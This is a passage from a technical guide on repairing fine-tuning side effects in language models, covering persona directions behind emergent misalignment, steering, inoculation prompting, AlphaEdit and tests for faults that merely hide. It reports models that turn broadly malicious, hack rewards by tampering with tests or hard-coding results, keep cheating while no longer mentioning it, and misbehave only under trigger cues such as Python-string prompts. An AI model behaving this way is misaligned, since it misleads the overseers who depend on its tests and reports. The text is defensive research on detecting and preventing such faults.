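The feature with the strongest effect, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while adding one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o therefore seems to involve several features with different effects.

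The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is less impressive given that Wang and colleagues had selected the feature partly because it rose in many of the same misaligned models. The feature is more interesting as an early warning, because it rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad and the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment became measurable only when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code.

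Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked the features on the training data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A developer investigating an unknown side effect would have to recognise them in that list.

### Removing and adding a persona subspace

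In July 2026 the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail Nadaf reported a more direct test in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf looked for the persona directions in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the descriptions of the writer.

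Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code. The resulting sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on average, where identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0.0008. Nadaf used four directions at each of three layers for the interventions.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives the usual formula for removing a direction $d$ of length one from an activation:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu)\cdot d\big)\, d$$

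where $\mu$ is the average activation. If $\mu$ is zero, $h$ is (3, 1) and $d$ is (0.6, 0.8), the activation's reading along $d$ is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times $d$ leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose reading along $d$ is zero.

After fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time. When Nadaf removed the persona directions at every step of training, it gave none. Removing random directions instead left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf also added the persona directions to the original model at five increasing strengths, which produced misalignment rates of 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent. At least 98 per cent of these answers were coherent, and adding a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment.

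The random control for removal was weaker than it looks. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space contain, on average, less than 0.1 per cent of an activation's squared length. The persona directions may contain much more, so removing them could disturb the model more, regardless of what they represent. Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equally large part of the activation.

Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Its score for giving such advice fell from the normal 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, and Nadaf ran no test that could rule this out. The result also comes from only one author and one model.

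The timing of the removal made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the directions only while the fine-tuned model was answering, and not during training, misalignment fell by 36 per cent (confidence interval 17 to 52). The remaining misbehaviour may arise through other paths, or removal at this stage may be a weaker intervention.

### Why changing the weights had less effect

Nadaf then applied the same projection to the weight gradients, so that training could not push the matrices that write to the residual stream along the persona directions. This made almost no difference, with 26.6 per cent of answers misaligned compared with 26.7 per cent without the projection. The experiments also differed in scope, as the gradient version trained only two kinds of matrix while the activation version trained seven.

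One possible explanation is that training affected the persona indirectly. Suppose an early layer learns to write more of a direction $u$ perpendicular to the persona direction $p$. If a later layer already maps $u$ to $p$, the activations will move along $p$ even though no weight change wrote along $p$. Removing $p$ from the activations prevents this, but removing it from the gradients does not.

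Three attempts to edit the weights after training also failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the change fine-tuning made to the weights, but that component was only 0.3 per cent of the change. In another, Nadaf edited the matrices to stop them writing along the persona directions, then added a persona vector to the activations. The misbehaviour returned at the same vector strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97 per cent of them lay in the space the edit was supposed to have cleared.

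These failures don't show that every weight edit would fail. All three attempts used the same method to translate persona directions into weight directions, and the resulting directions matched the ones that affect misalignment no better than chance. Nadaf found another set of weight directions where fine-tuning concentrates its changes, but didn't try editing those after training.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

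The path may also depend on how a developer fine-tunes the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on insecure code. It gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time when they used low-rank adapters and 0.3 per cent when they trained all the weights. The method made little difference when they trained on bad medical advice, with rates of about 25 per cent for adapters and 22 per cent for full fine-tuning.

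Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter can't easily build a separate solution for insecure code, so training uses the persona the model already has. The misalignment rate did fall from 10.4 to 1.3 per cent as they increased the adapter's rank from 1 to 64. But the larger adapters also learned the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause. The pattern also didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-weight models.

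They also tested a persona direction, which they calculated from the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers in each experiment.

| Experiment | No intervention | Persona direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to a model that shares only pre-training with its source | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Remove the direction while a model trained on bad medical advice is answering | 21.4 | 9.8 | about 22 |
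| Steer away from the direction while training on bad medical advice (32 billion weights) | 19.2 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| Steer away from the direction while training on bad medical advice (7 billion weights) | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5–19.4 |

In three further runs of the first experiment, the persona direction produced misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. The effect is small but specific to the persona direction, as is the drop in the second experiment.

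Steering away from the persona during training made the misbehaviour worse. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensates by pushing the model further along the persona direction. For example, if learning the bad advice requires a reading of 3 along it and steering subtracts 4, the weights have to supply 7. When the steering stops, the reading is 7 instead of 3. Projection doesn't create this incentive, because it sets the reading to the same value whatever the weights supply.

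Removing the direction by projection while training an adapter on insecure code did reduce misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found that 2.0 per cent of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 per cent when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code almost as often, at 8.0 per cent compared with 10.4 per cent. Blocking a persona therefore doesn't always stop the model from learning the narrow task, although it did in Nadaf's experiment. However, the tendency to write insecure code was weak to begin with.

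Drake and Eberstadt built a second persona vector without using any misaligned models. Adding it to several models also caused misalignment, but removing it from the model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce that model's misalignment. A direction can therefore produce a behaviour when added without being the path that produces it in a particular model.

### Finding a behaviour does not show where to edit it

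Causal tracing, which is used to locate where a model stores a fact, helped determine which layer ROME edits. Using 652 facts in GPT-J, Hase and colleagues tested whether a stronger tracing effect at a layer predicts a more successful ROME edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Edits worked in almost every layer except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. But the tracing results also added little with other editing methods, or when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact, explaining at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in any test.

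Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. If layer 5 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", an edit that makes layer 9 add 5 to the score for "Paris" can change the answer to "Paris" without changing the stored fact. Tracing shows where information passes through the existing model, but it doesn't show where a new signal would work best.

Later studies have found the same gap for other behaviours. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined how five models choose a plus or minus sign in mathematics. All five made the choice in late layers along a single direction, yet the same intervention worked 4 per cent of the time in one model and 93 per cent in another. In some models, several components wrote the same information, or later layers restored what the intervention had changed.

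Knowing which layers are linked to a mistake can still help. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning models on human corrections to AI agents' mistakes: the usual method, and training only the layers it had linked to the mistakes. In a Qwen model, the restricted method trained 3.3 million weights instead of 15 million. It was slightly less effective at correcting mistakes but preserved more of the model's other behaviour. Results in other model families were mixed, and the paper's two proposed rules for predicting when the method would work both failed.

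Testing a weak version of an intervention seems to predict the effects of a stronger one better than knowing where the memory is located. In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), a memory's location added little to forecasts of how selectively an intervention would act on it. The effect of a weak intervention predicted the effects of stronger ones much better, with an AUC of about 0.80 to 0.83 in three models.

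### How far the comparison with contact forces holds

A patching result describes how one component affects the output while the rest of the model stays as it is. It can't be reused after an edit, which changes what later components receive, or after further training, which changes the components themselves.

Engineers can solve their problem with blocked forces, but language model researchers have no equivalent. A weak trial intervention is more like tapping a structure with a hammer to measure a transfer function, and the result may not hold for a much stronger intervention.

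The comparison also fails because editing a layer that doesn't store a fact can still change the model's answer, whereas softening a mount that transmits no vibration won't make a car quieter. Such an edit is more like a loudspeaker that cancels a noise, because it adds a new signal and doesn't have to act on the original path.

### The evidence needed to establish a path

Parallel paths are the main reason a single experiment isn't enough. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score for a harmful answer, and a second adds 2 only when the first is missing. Removing the first alone lowers the score by 1, and removing the second alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers it by 3. A developer who tested the components separately would find only a third of the effect.

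A reasonable standard of proof for a path has four parts:

1. **Removal.** Taking the path out of the fixed model should reduce the side effect, and the developer should check what else it reduces.
2. **Insertion.** Adding the same activations or direction to the original model should produce the side effect while its answers stay coherent.
3. **Matched random controls.** Random changes at the same layers should do neither. They should involve the same number of directions and alter the activations by the same amount.
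4. **Parallel paths.** The developer should remove suspected paths in pairs as well as singly, and repeat the fine-tuning with the main path blocked to see whether the effect returns by another route.

The persona experiments largely meet the requirement for insertion, but the removal results account for only part of the effect. Removing the persona from a trained model cut misalignment by about a third in Nadaf's test and by about half in Drake and Eberstadt's.

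*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows how much the internal path carrying an effect can vary, even between similar tasks. The researchers studied how a model tracks a changing state under two sets of mathematical rules. Under one set, cutting a single attention connection removed 94 per cent of the effect. Restoring the connection brought the effect back, and matched controls left it intact. Under the other set, no single component accounted for more than 24 per cent of the effect, and a route of four connections accounted for 68.7 per cent. A repair that blocked only those four connections would leave nearly a third of the effect in place.

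## Step 4: Choose where to act

Several repairs can bring the same faulty behaviour back to normal while leaving the rest of the model in very different states. An invented linear example shows how. Suppose two internal directions drive three behaviours, A, B and C. The behaviours' sensitivities to the two directions are (2, 1) for A, (1.5, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C. Training has moved the model by 0.7 along direction 1 and 0.1 along direction 2, so A has shifted by 2 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.5, B by 1.05 and C by 0.1. The developer has noticed only A. Each of these four repairs brings it back to zero:

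| Repair | Change along the two directions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| Act on direction 2 alone | (0, −1.5) | 0 | 1.05 | −1.4 |
| Act on direction 1 alone | (−0.75, 0) | 0 | −0.075 | 0.1 |
| Make the smallest joint change | (−0.6, −0.3) | 0 | 0.15 | −0.2 |
| Undo the source | (−0.7, −0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who tested only A could not tell the four repairs apart. Acting on direction 2 alone leaves B as it was and makes the shift in C 14 times as large. Undoing the source is cleaner than the smallest joint change, though slightly larger (a length of 0.71, compared with 0.67). A filter that corrected only A's output would leave B at 1.05 and C at 0.1.

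Undoing the training that caused the side effects works perfectly here because the model learned nothing worth keeping from it. Real fine-tuning has a purpose, and most repairs are designed to keep what the model was meant to learn.

### At the source

The closest real equivalent to undoing the source is to remove or rewrite the bad examples and retrain from a version of the model that never saw them. This is harder when the fault appears in most of the data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studied six cases in which a wanted and an unwanted trait occurred in the same answers, such as technical vocabulary in harmful financial advice. Models trained on a full set of clean answers learned the wanted trait with little of the unwanted one. But if only 5 per cent of the examples are clean, filtering leaves very little data, and models trained on that 5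 per cent alone learned much less of the wanted trait. Repeating the same examples until training was as long as usual helped, but made the answers substantially worse.

Filtering therefore suits a fault confined to a small part of the data, or one where somebody can write clean replacements.

There is less evidence on correcting rewards, because OpenAI changed the data as well as the reward when it fixed the goblin habit. A corrected reward affects only later training. To remove what the model already learned from the old reward, the developer has to go back to a version saved before that reward was introduced. Sometimes nobody knows a practical way to write a better reward.

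### Holding the rest of the model in place

Developers who can't clean the data can try to stop training from changing other behaviours. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on four sets of subtly harmful examples: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. A good defence would prevent broad misalignment but still let the model learn the narrow task, which stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach it. The table averages the results for the 7-billion-weight model over the four sets. Each result comes from a single run.

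| Defence during training | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers on the trained task (%) | Incoherent answers to general questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| Penalty on changes in output probabilities | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
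| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |

Kaczér and colleagues' penalty on output probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler penalty that Soligo and colleagues used, except that it measures the change on the training data rather than on other subjects. It therefore also hinders learning of the narrow task, and it nearly halved what the model learned of that task.

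This version of the penalty can also block harmless tasks. In one test, the model had to simplify algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the three altered versions, but training with the penalty reached only 0 or 1 per cent. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where the model scored 45 per cent with it and 42 without. The original model had scored zero on both tasks, so a low starting score can't fully explain the failure in algebra.

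Mixing in ordinary conversations left the narrow task intact, and choosing the conversations carefully worked better than picking them at random. Kaczér and colleagues looked for answers that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does. If $L_{mis}$ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on an answer and $L_{al}$ is the aligned model's loss, the score is

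$$s = \frac{L_{mis} - L_{al}}{L_{al} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5, and one with losses of 3.3 and 3.0 scores 0.1. Training on the first kind penalises a shift towards misalignment more strongly. The misaligned models had not been trained on the dataset under test, so a developer could prepare the selection before seeing a customer's data.

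Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the model less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

Soligo and colleagues had less success with mixed-in data, perhaps because they used good advice on other subjects instead of general conversations.

### Preventative steering

In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, steering a model away from a bad persona during training made the model worse afterwards, because the weights learned to compensate for the steering. Preventative steering uses the same compensation in reverse, by adding the persona direction to the activations during training and removing it afterwards. If learning the data requires a reading of 3 along that direction and the steering adds 4, the weights have to supply −1. Once the steering stops, the reading is −1 instead of the 3 it would have been without steering.

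*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on answers from an "evil" persona. The model's average reading along the persona direction was 5.7 above the original model's after ordinary training, and 7.0 below it after training with preventative steering.

They also tested whether it matters if training pushes the model towards or away from the persona. Without any steering, they forced the part of the gradient along the persona direction to push away from the persona at every layer. This cut the model's score for evil answers from 90.0 to 0.5 out of 100. Forcing it towards the persona while training on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, although this kind of forcing also made answers much less coherent. Deleting that part of the gradient barely changed the score, which was 89.6. Nadaf likewise found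 that projecting the persona out of the weight gradients made little difference. An effective defence of this kind seems to need to reverse the push or act on more than one direction.

Steering can also weaken a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues trained an already evil model on more evil data, and its score ended up 61 points lower with steering than with no defence.

The method has failed in several ways:

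- **Reinforcement learning.** Kaczér and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent. With weak steering towards an evil persona it stayed at 66, and with strong steering it fell to 38. In reinforcement learning the model generates the answers it learns from, so steering may have spoiled its training material.
- **Some traits.** Steering reduced a score for hallucination, the invention of facts, only from 99.3 to 86.0.
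- **Wanted behaviour.** It reduced learning of the narrow task in three of Kaczér and colleagues' four datasets.

A measurement that takes little compute can give some warning before training. Grant and colleagues calculated whether adding a direction would turn the gradient away from a trait. They predicted that an evil direction would protect against sycophancy but that a sycophantic direction would not protect against evil. Training confirmed both predictions. The strongest evil steering cut the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, while the strongest sycophantic steering left the evil score at 81.4, compared with 91.7 without a defence. The measurement isn't fully reliable, because it was also favourable for hallucination in the case where steering barely helped.

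### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting needs no access to the model's internals. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes that instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to always speak Spanish, it answered in English once the instruction was removed, often still in capitals.

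A one-sentence prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors failed.

Ren's force analysis suggests why. The push on a token's score depends on the gap between its current probability and the target. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, training pushes its score up by 0.99 times the learning rate. If a prompt has already raised the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1 times the learning rate, which puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish everywhere. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts reduced the average loss on evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36, which fits this explanation. Preventative steering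 raised the loss to 3.97 at the strength they used, so the two methods don't protect the model in the same way.

Tan and colleagues argue that the user's request in the educational version of the insecure-code data acted as an inoculation too.

In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. One set contained coding answers that passed a visible test by hard-coding the result. With two of the four prompts they tried, a model trained entirely on these answers wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. The model could still learn to write valid code from these answers while learning less of the cheating.

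Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change its effect. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the effect. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying candidate prompts on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the fault most strongly. In four of five cases, how strongly a prompt brought out the fault correlated with how well it later protected the model (0.57 to 0.90). In the fifth, no prompt brought out the fault, so the prompts could not be compared.

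Two of the six models tested also became more willing to misbehave when asked to. *Conditional misalignment* raises the further problem that the fault may return in some contexts. Step 5 covers this problem.

### When inoculation suppresses wanted traits

Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its use of capital letters, though this did not happen in a Qwen model. Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe another case, in which inoculating a model against playfulness stopped it from learning empathy.

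Grant and colleagues measured how much the defences also block harmless learning. They wrote all their evil training answers in capitals, a habit the model ought to learn. Without a defence, it wrote 99.4 per cent of its text in capitals. They then set each defence to a strength at which about half of this habit survived, 50.8 per cent with preventative steering and 54.8 per cent with inoculation. At those settings, the evil score fell from 91.9 to 37.5 with steering and to 31.5 with inoculation. Stronger settings blocked nearly all the evil behaviour, but they blocked the capitals too.

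Stratified inoculation, the method Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose, reduces this problem if the developer can find a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The developer pairs these with varied ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt. In the main tests, 5 per cent of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data. On average over the six cases, the models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than with ordinary inoculation.

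Putting faulty examples in the clean group substantially increased the unwanted trait, while inoculating clean examples by mistake had little effect. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore leave it out of the clean group.

### Reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Researchers have also tried inoculation on the kind of training that companies use for their products. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) found that learning to hack rewards can lead to wider misalignment, much as training on insecure code does. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per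 cent.

That figure refers to the wider misalignment, not the hacking. A flawed reward still scores hacks highly, so inoculation isn't a substitute for fixing the reward.

There is also a risk specific to reinforcement learning, because the model writes the answers it is trained on. A prompt that permits hacking can lead it to try more hacks, and the reward then reinforces those that work. Wichers and colleagues suggest generating the answers with the ordinary prompt and adding the inoculation prompt only for the weight update, but they did not test this.

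Inoculation doesn't have to interfere with learning. In Kaczér and colleagues' maths experiment, the model reached 91 per cent accuracy with or without the inoculation prompt. But the task offered little opportunity for hacking, so the experiment didn't measure the added risk.

### Inoculation adapters

A prompt can't bring out a trait that the model refuses to show or isn't able to show. Riché and colleagues therefore replace the prompt with a low-rank adapter:

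1. Train an adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data.
3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with the second.

The frozen adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that the model could not write on request. The aim was to teach the model French but not the cipher. The adapters achieved this, while inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. Adapters also suppressed hate speech that the original model refused to produce when prompted.

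A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, so the benefit doesn't come just from disturbing the training. The examples used to train the protective adapter don't need to come from the same source as the main training data, so a developer could train one for a common fault and reuse it.

Across nine test cases, the basic version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. Versions that learned when to weaken the frozen adapter kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The confidence intervals were wide, so it isn't clear how much better adapters are than the best alternatives.

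The Kullback–Leibler penalty did worst overall in these tests, although it had prevented broad misalignment well in Kaczér and colleagues' study. Kaczér and colleagues wanted nothing to spread beyond the training task, which favoured a method that limited every change, whereas Riché and colleagues wanted one trait to spread and the other not to. The rankings are of little use until a developer decides which of these outcomes they need.

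### AlphaEdit and its null space

The remaining weight-based option is to edit the model after training. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to make factual edits that cannot affect a chosen set of other facts. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of facts to protect. The method finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ whose eigenvalues are zero, which are the directions that no protected key uses. If these are the columns of $U_0$, the projection onto them is

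$$P = U_0U_0^T, \qquad PK_0 = 0$$

The editor multiplies any proposed weight change $\Delta$ by $P$. Because $\Delta PK_0 = 0$, the edited matrix gives exactly the same output as before for every protected key. For a single edit with no other terms in the objective, the smallest such change has the same form as ROME's, with $P$ in place of $C^{-1}$. The share of it that leaks to another key $k$ is

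$$\frac{k_*^TPk}{k_*^TPk_*}$$

Suppose keys have three components and none of the protected keys uses the third. $P$ then keeps only the third component. If the edited key is $k_* = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, an ordinary rank-one edit that ignored the other keys would have 60 per cent of its full effect on a protected key such as (1, 0, 0) and 64 per cent on an unprotected key such as (0, 0.6, 0.8). With the projection, the edit has no effect on the protected key and its full effect on the unprotected one, because it has moved into the part of the space that the protected sample did not cover.

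In practice, Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. No eigenvalue is exactly zero, so they treat those below 0.01 as zero, and even protected keys keep a small component in the allowed directions. These are their results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 after 2,000 edits:

| Method | New fact preferred (%) | New fact preferred in rewordings (%) | Old fact still preferred for neighbours (%) |
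|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit does much better than the older methods on all three measures, but the neighbours' score still fell by more than 21 points. This would not happen if the protected sample covered the neighbours' keys and the projection were exact.

### After thousands of edits

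Small disturbances can add up over many edits. Suppose each edit disturbs a protected output by 0.1 per cent of its size. After 2,000 edits, the total disturbance would be about $\sqrt{2000} \times 0.1 = 4.5$ per cent if the directions were random, and 200 per cent if they were all the same.

*BetaEdit* (2026) measured this leakage in Llama 3 over 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and was often larger than MEMIT's, even though MEMIT has no guarantee against leakage. *BetaEdit* attributes the leakage to AlphaEdit's approximate null space, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) gives the same explanation, which is that a finite sample of keys can only approximate the projection.

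Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and got nearly the same scores for new facts, rewordings and neighbours. They then made up to 10,000 edits, testing the model after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most the original study had tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. The edited models also became worse at general language tasks and at deciding which requests to refuse. Worse refusal decisions are a distant side effect of correcting facts, and a test of only factual questions would miss them.

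AlphaEdit's advantage also carried over unevenly to newer models. In the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2, 2,000 edits reduced the neighbours' score from 85 to 60 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the uneven results to assumptions about model structure that don't hold for some newer designs.

Weight edits can also target a passage that a model has memorised. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, change what selected neurons add to the residual stream, without switching the neurons off, because each neuron may serve several purposes. If $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the stream into token scores and $u_s$ is its column for the token to suppress, the change to a neuron's output vector is

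$$\Delta v = \delta\,(W_UW_U^T)^{-1}u_s$$

where $\delta$ is the requested change in that token's score. This is the closest possible match to changing one token's score and no others. With at most five such changes per passage, 24 per cent of 634 passages could still be recovered from a 7-billion-weight model by generating 21 outputs from the opening words. The closest earlier method left 32 per cent recoverable and needed about 75 times as many changes.

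Edits like these suit a known fact or passage. They are harder to apply to a broad disposition. Nadaf, for example, tried three times to remove a persona from the weights and failed each time.

### At the output

A system prompt or filter is the quickest fix to install and the easiest to remove, but it works only where it is installed. OpenAI added its instruction about goblins only to Codex, so GPT-5.5 could still mention them elsewhere.

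Wichers and colleagues tested instructions of this kind on models trained on flawed data without inoculation. They tried seven prompts warning that the user might be wrong, and the best reduced sycophancy only slightly. A safety instruction also made little difference to a model that had learned to give restaurant reviews higher scores whenever they mentioned ambience. On the coding task, every inoculation prompt they tried worked better than adding an instruction after training. The two methods can be combined, and in the review test a suitable instruction slightly improved most of the inoculated models.

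Filters check or restrict the text itself. MemFree, which Hakimi and colleagues describe, prevents a model from producing word sequences that occur in its training data. Such a filter can reliably stop exact copying, but a paraphrase will pass, and the filter has to run on every answer. Filters also only help with faults that someone can describe in advance, so a filter against goblins would not have caught the raccoons and pigeons.

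### Matching the repair to the fault

The choice depends mainly on whether the developer can still retrain the model, what else the training was supposed to teach, and how soon the fault has to stop.

| Place | Repair | When it suits | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Remove or rewrite bad data and retrain | A small, identifiable part of the data carries the fault, or clean replacements exist | Retraining, and sometimes too little data left |
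| Source | Correct the reward and retrain from an earlier version | The reward clearly favours the fault | Little evidence on its separate effect |
| Path, during training | Penalty on change elsewhere | The new behaviour should stay narrow | Can block unusual tasks and wanted generalisation |
| Path, during training | Selected ordinary data | The model has to learn a narrow task fully | Extra data, and misaligned models to select it with |
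| Path, during training | Preventative steering | The fault has a known direction, even if the model already shows it | Poor results in reinforcement learning, and weaker learning of wanted traits |
| Path, during training | Inoculation prompting | The model shows the fault when asked | Sensitive to wording, and may suppress wanted traits |
| Path, during training | Inoculation adapter | The model can't or won't show the fault when asked | An extra adapter to train, and some loss of wanted traits |
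| Weights, afterwards | AlphaEdit | Up to a few thousand factual corrections | Damage to facts outside the protected sample, which grows with more edits |
| Output | System prompt or filter | The fault has to stop today, while a slower repair is under way | The source and the other side effects remain |

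## Step 5: Check whether the fault is gone or only hidden

If a developer repeats the test that revealed a fault and the faulty answers no longer appear, the repair may have removed the fault or only hidden it. The model may now give malicious answers only in contexts that the test leaves out, such as prompts that look like computer code. Or the fault may have taken another form, as when a model keeps cheating but stops mentioning it.

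An engineer can test a range of frequencies to find the new resonances that a tuned absorber creates, but a developer can't test every possible prompt and has to work out which ones might bring the fault back.

### Repairs that passed the standard test

In *Conditional misalignment*, Jan Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three greatly reduced misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, often to almost none. The researchers then made the prompts resemble the training data by changing the questions or adding a system prompt.

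One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on a truthfulness test did not fall. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

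The table shows results for insecure code. In the first four rows, the researchers mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations. The last row shows results for the educational version of the data.

| Training | Model | Cue in the test | Misaligned without the cue (%) | Misaligned with the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
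| 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | under 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Educational insecure code | GPT-4.1 | A note about preparing class materials | near 0 | 7.1 |

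Cutting the insecure code from 90 to 20 per cent of the data made little difference to GPT-4o once the cue was present. Results also differed between questions in ways the averages don't show. When the researchers asked the model what it would wish for, some mixtures with more insecure code produced fewer misaligned answers than mixtures with less, and extra training runs confirmed this.

The last row suggests that a legitimate reason in the request partly confined the misalignment in GPT-4.1. The educational control had originally seemed to show that such a reason prevents it. The note brought the misalignment back even though it said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. The misalignment rate of models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the wording alone was not responsible. In GPT-4o, however, the rate with the note was only 0.3 per cent.

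### Why good data can confine a fault

The earlier two-weight example of bad medical advice also shows how dilution can confine a fault. If the second feature is now a coding format, a coding prompt is (2, 1) and an ordinary prompt is (2, 0). Training on bad code alone again gives the weights (0.4, 0.2), which affect ordinary prompts too.

If the data also include good conversations, the score on (2, 0) must be zero, and the only solution is (0, 1). Ordinary prompts are now safe, but any question in the coding format gets the full score of 1, whatever its subject.

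Corrective fine-tuning starts from (0.4, 0.2) and trains only on ordinary prompts. These don't contain the format feature, so training can change only the first weight. It ends at (0, 0.2), and a coding prompt still has a score of 0.2. Dilution leaves a much higher score, and Dubiński and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

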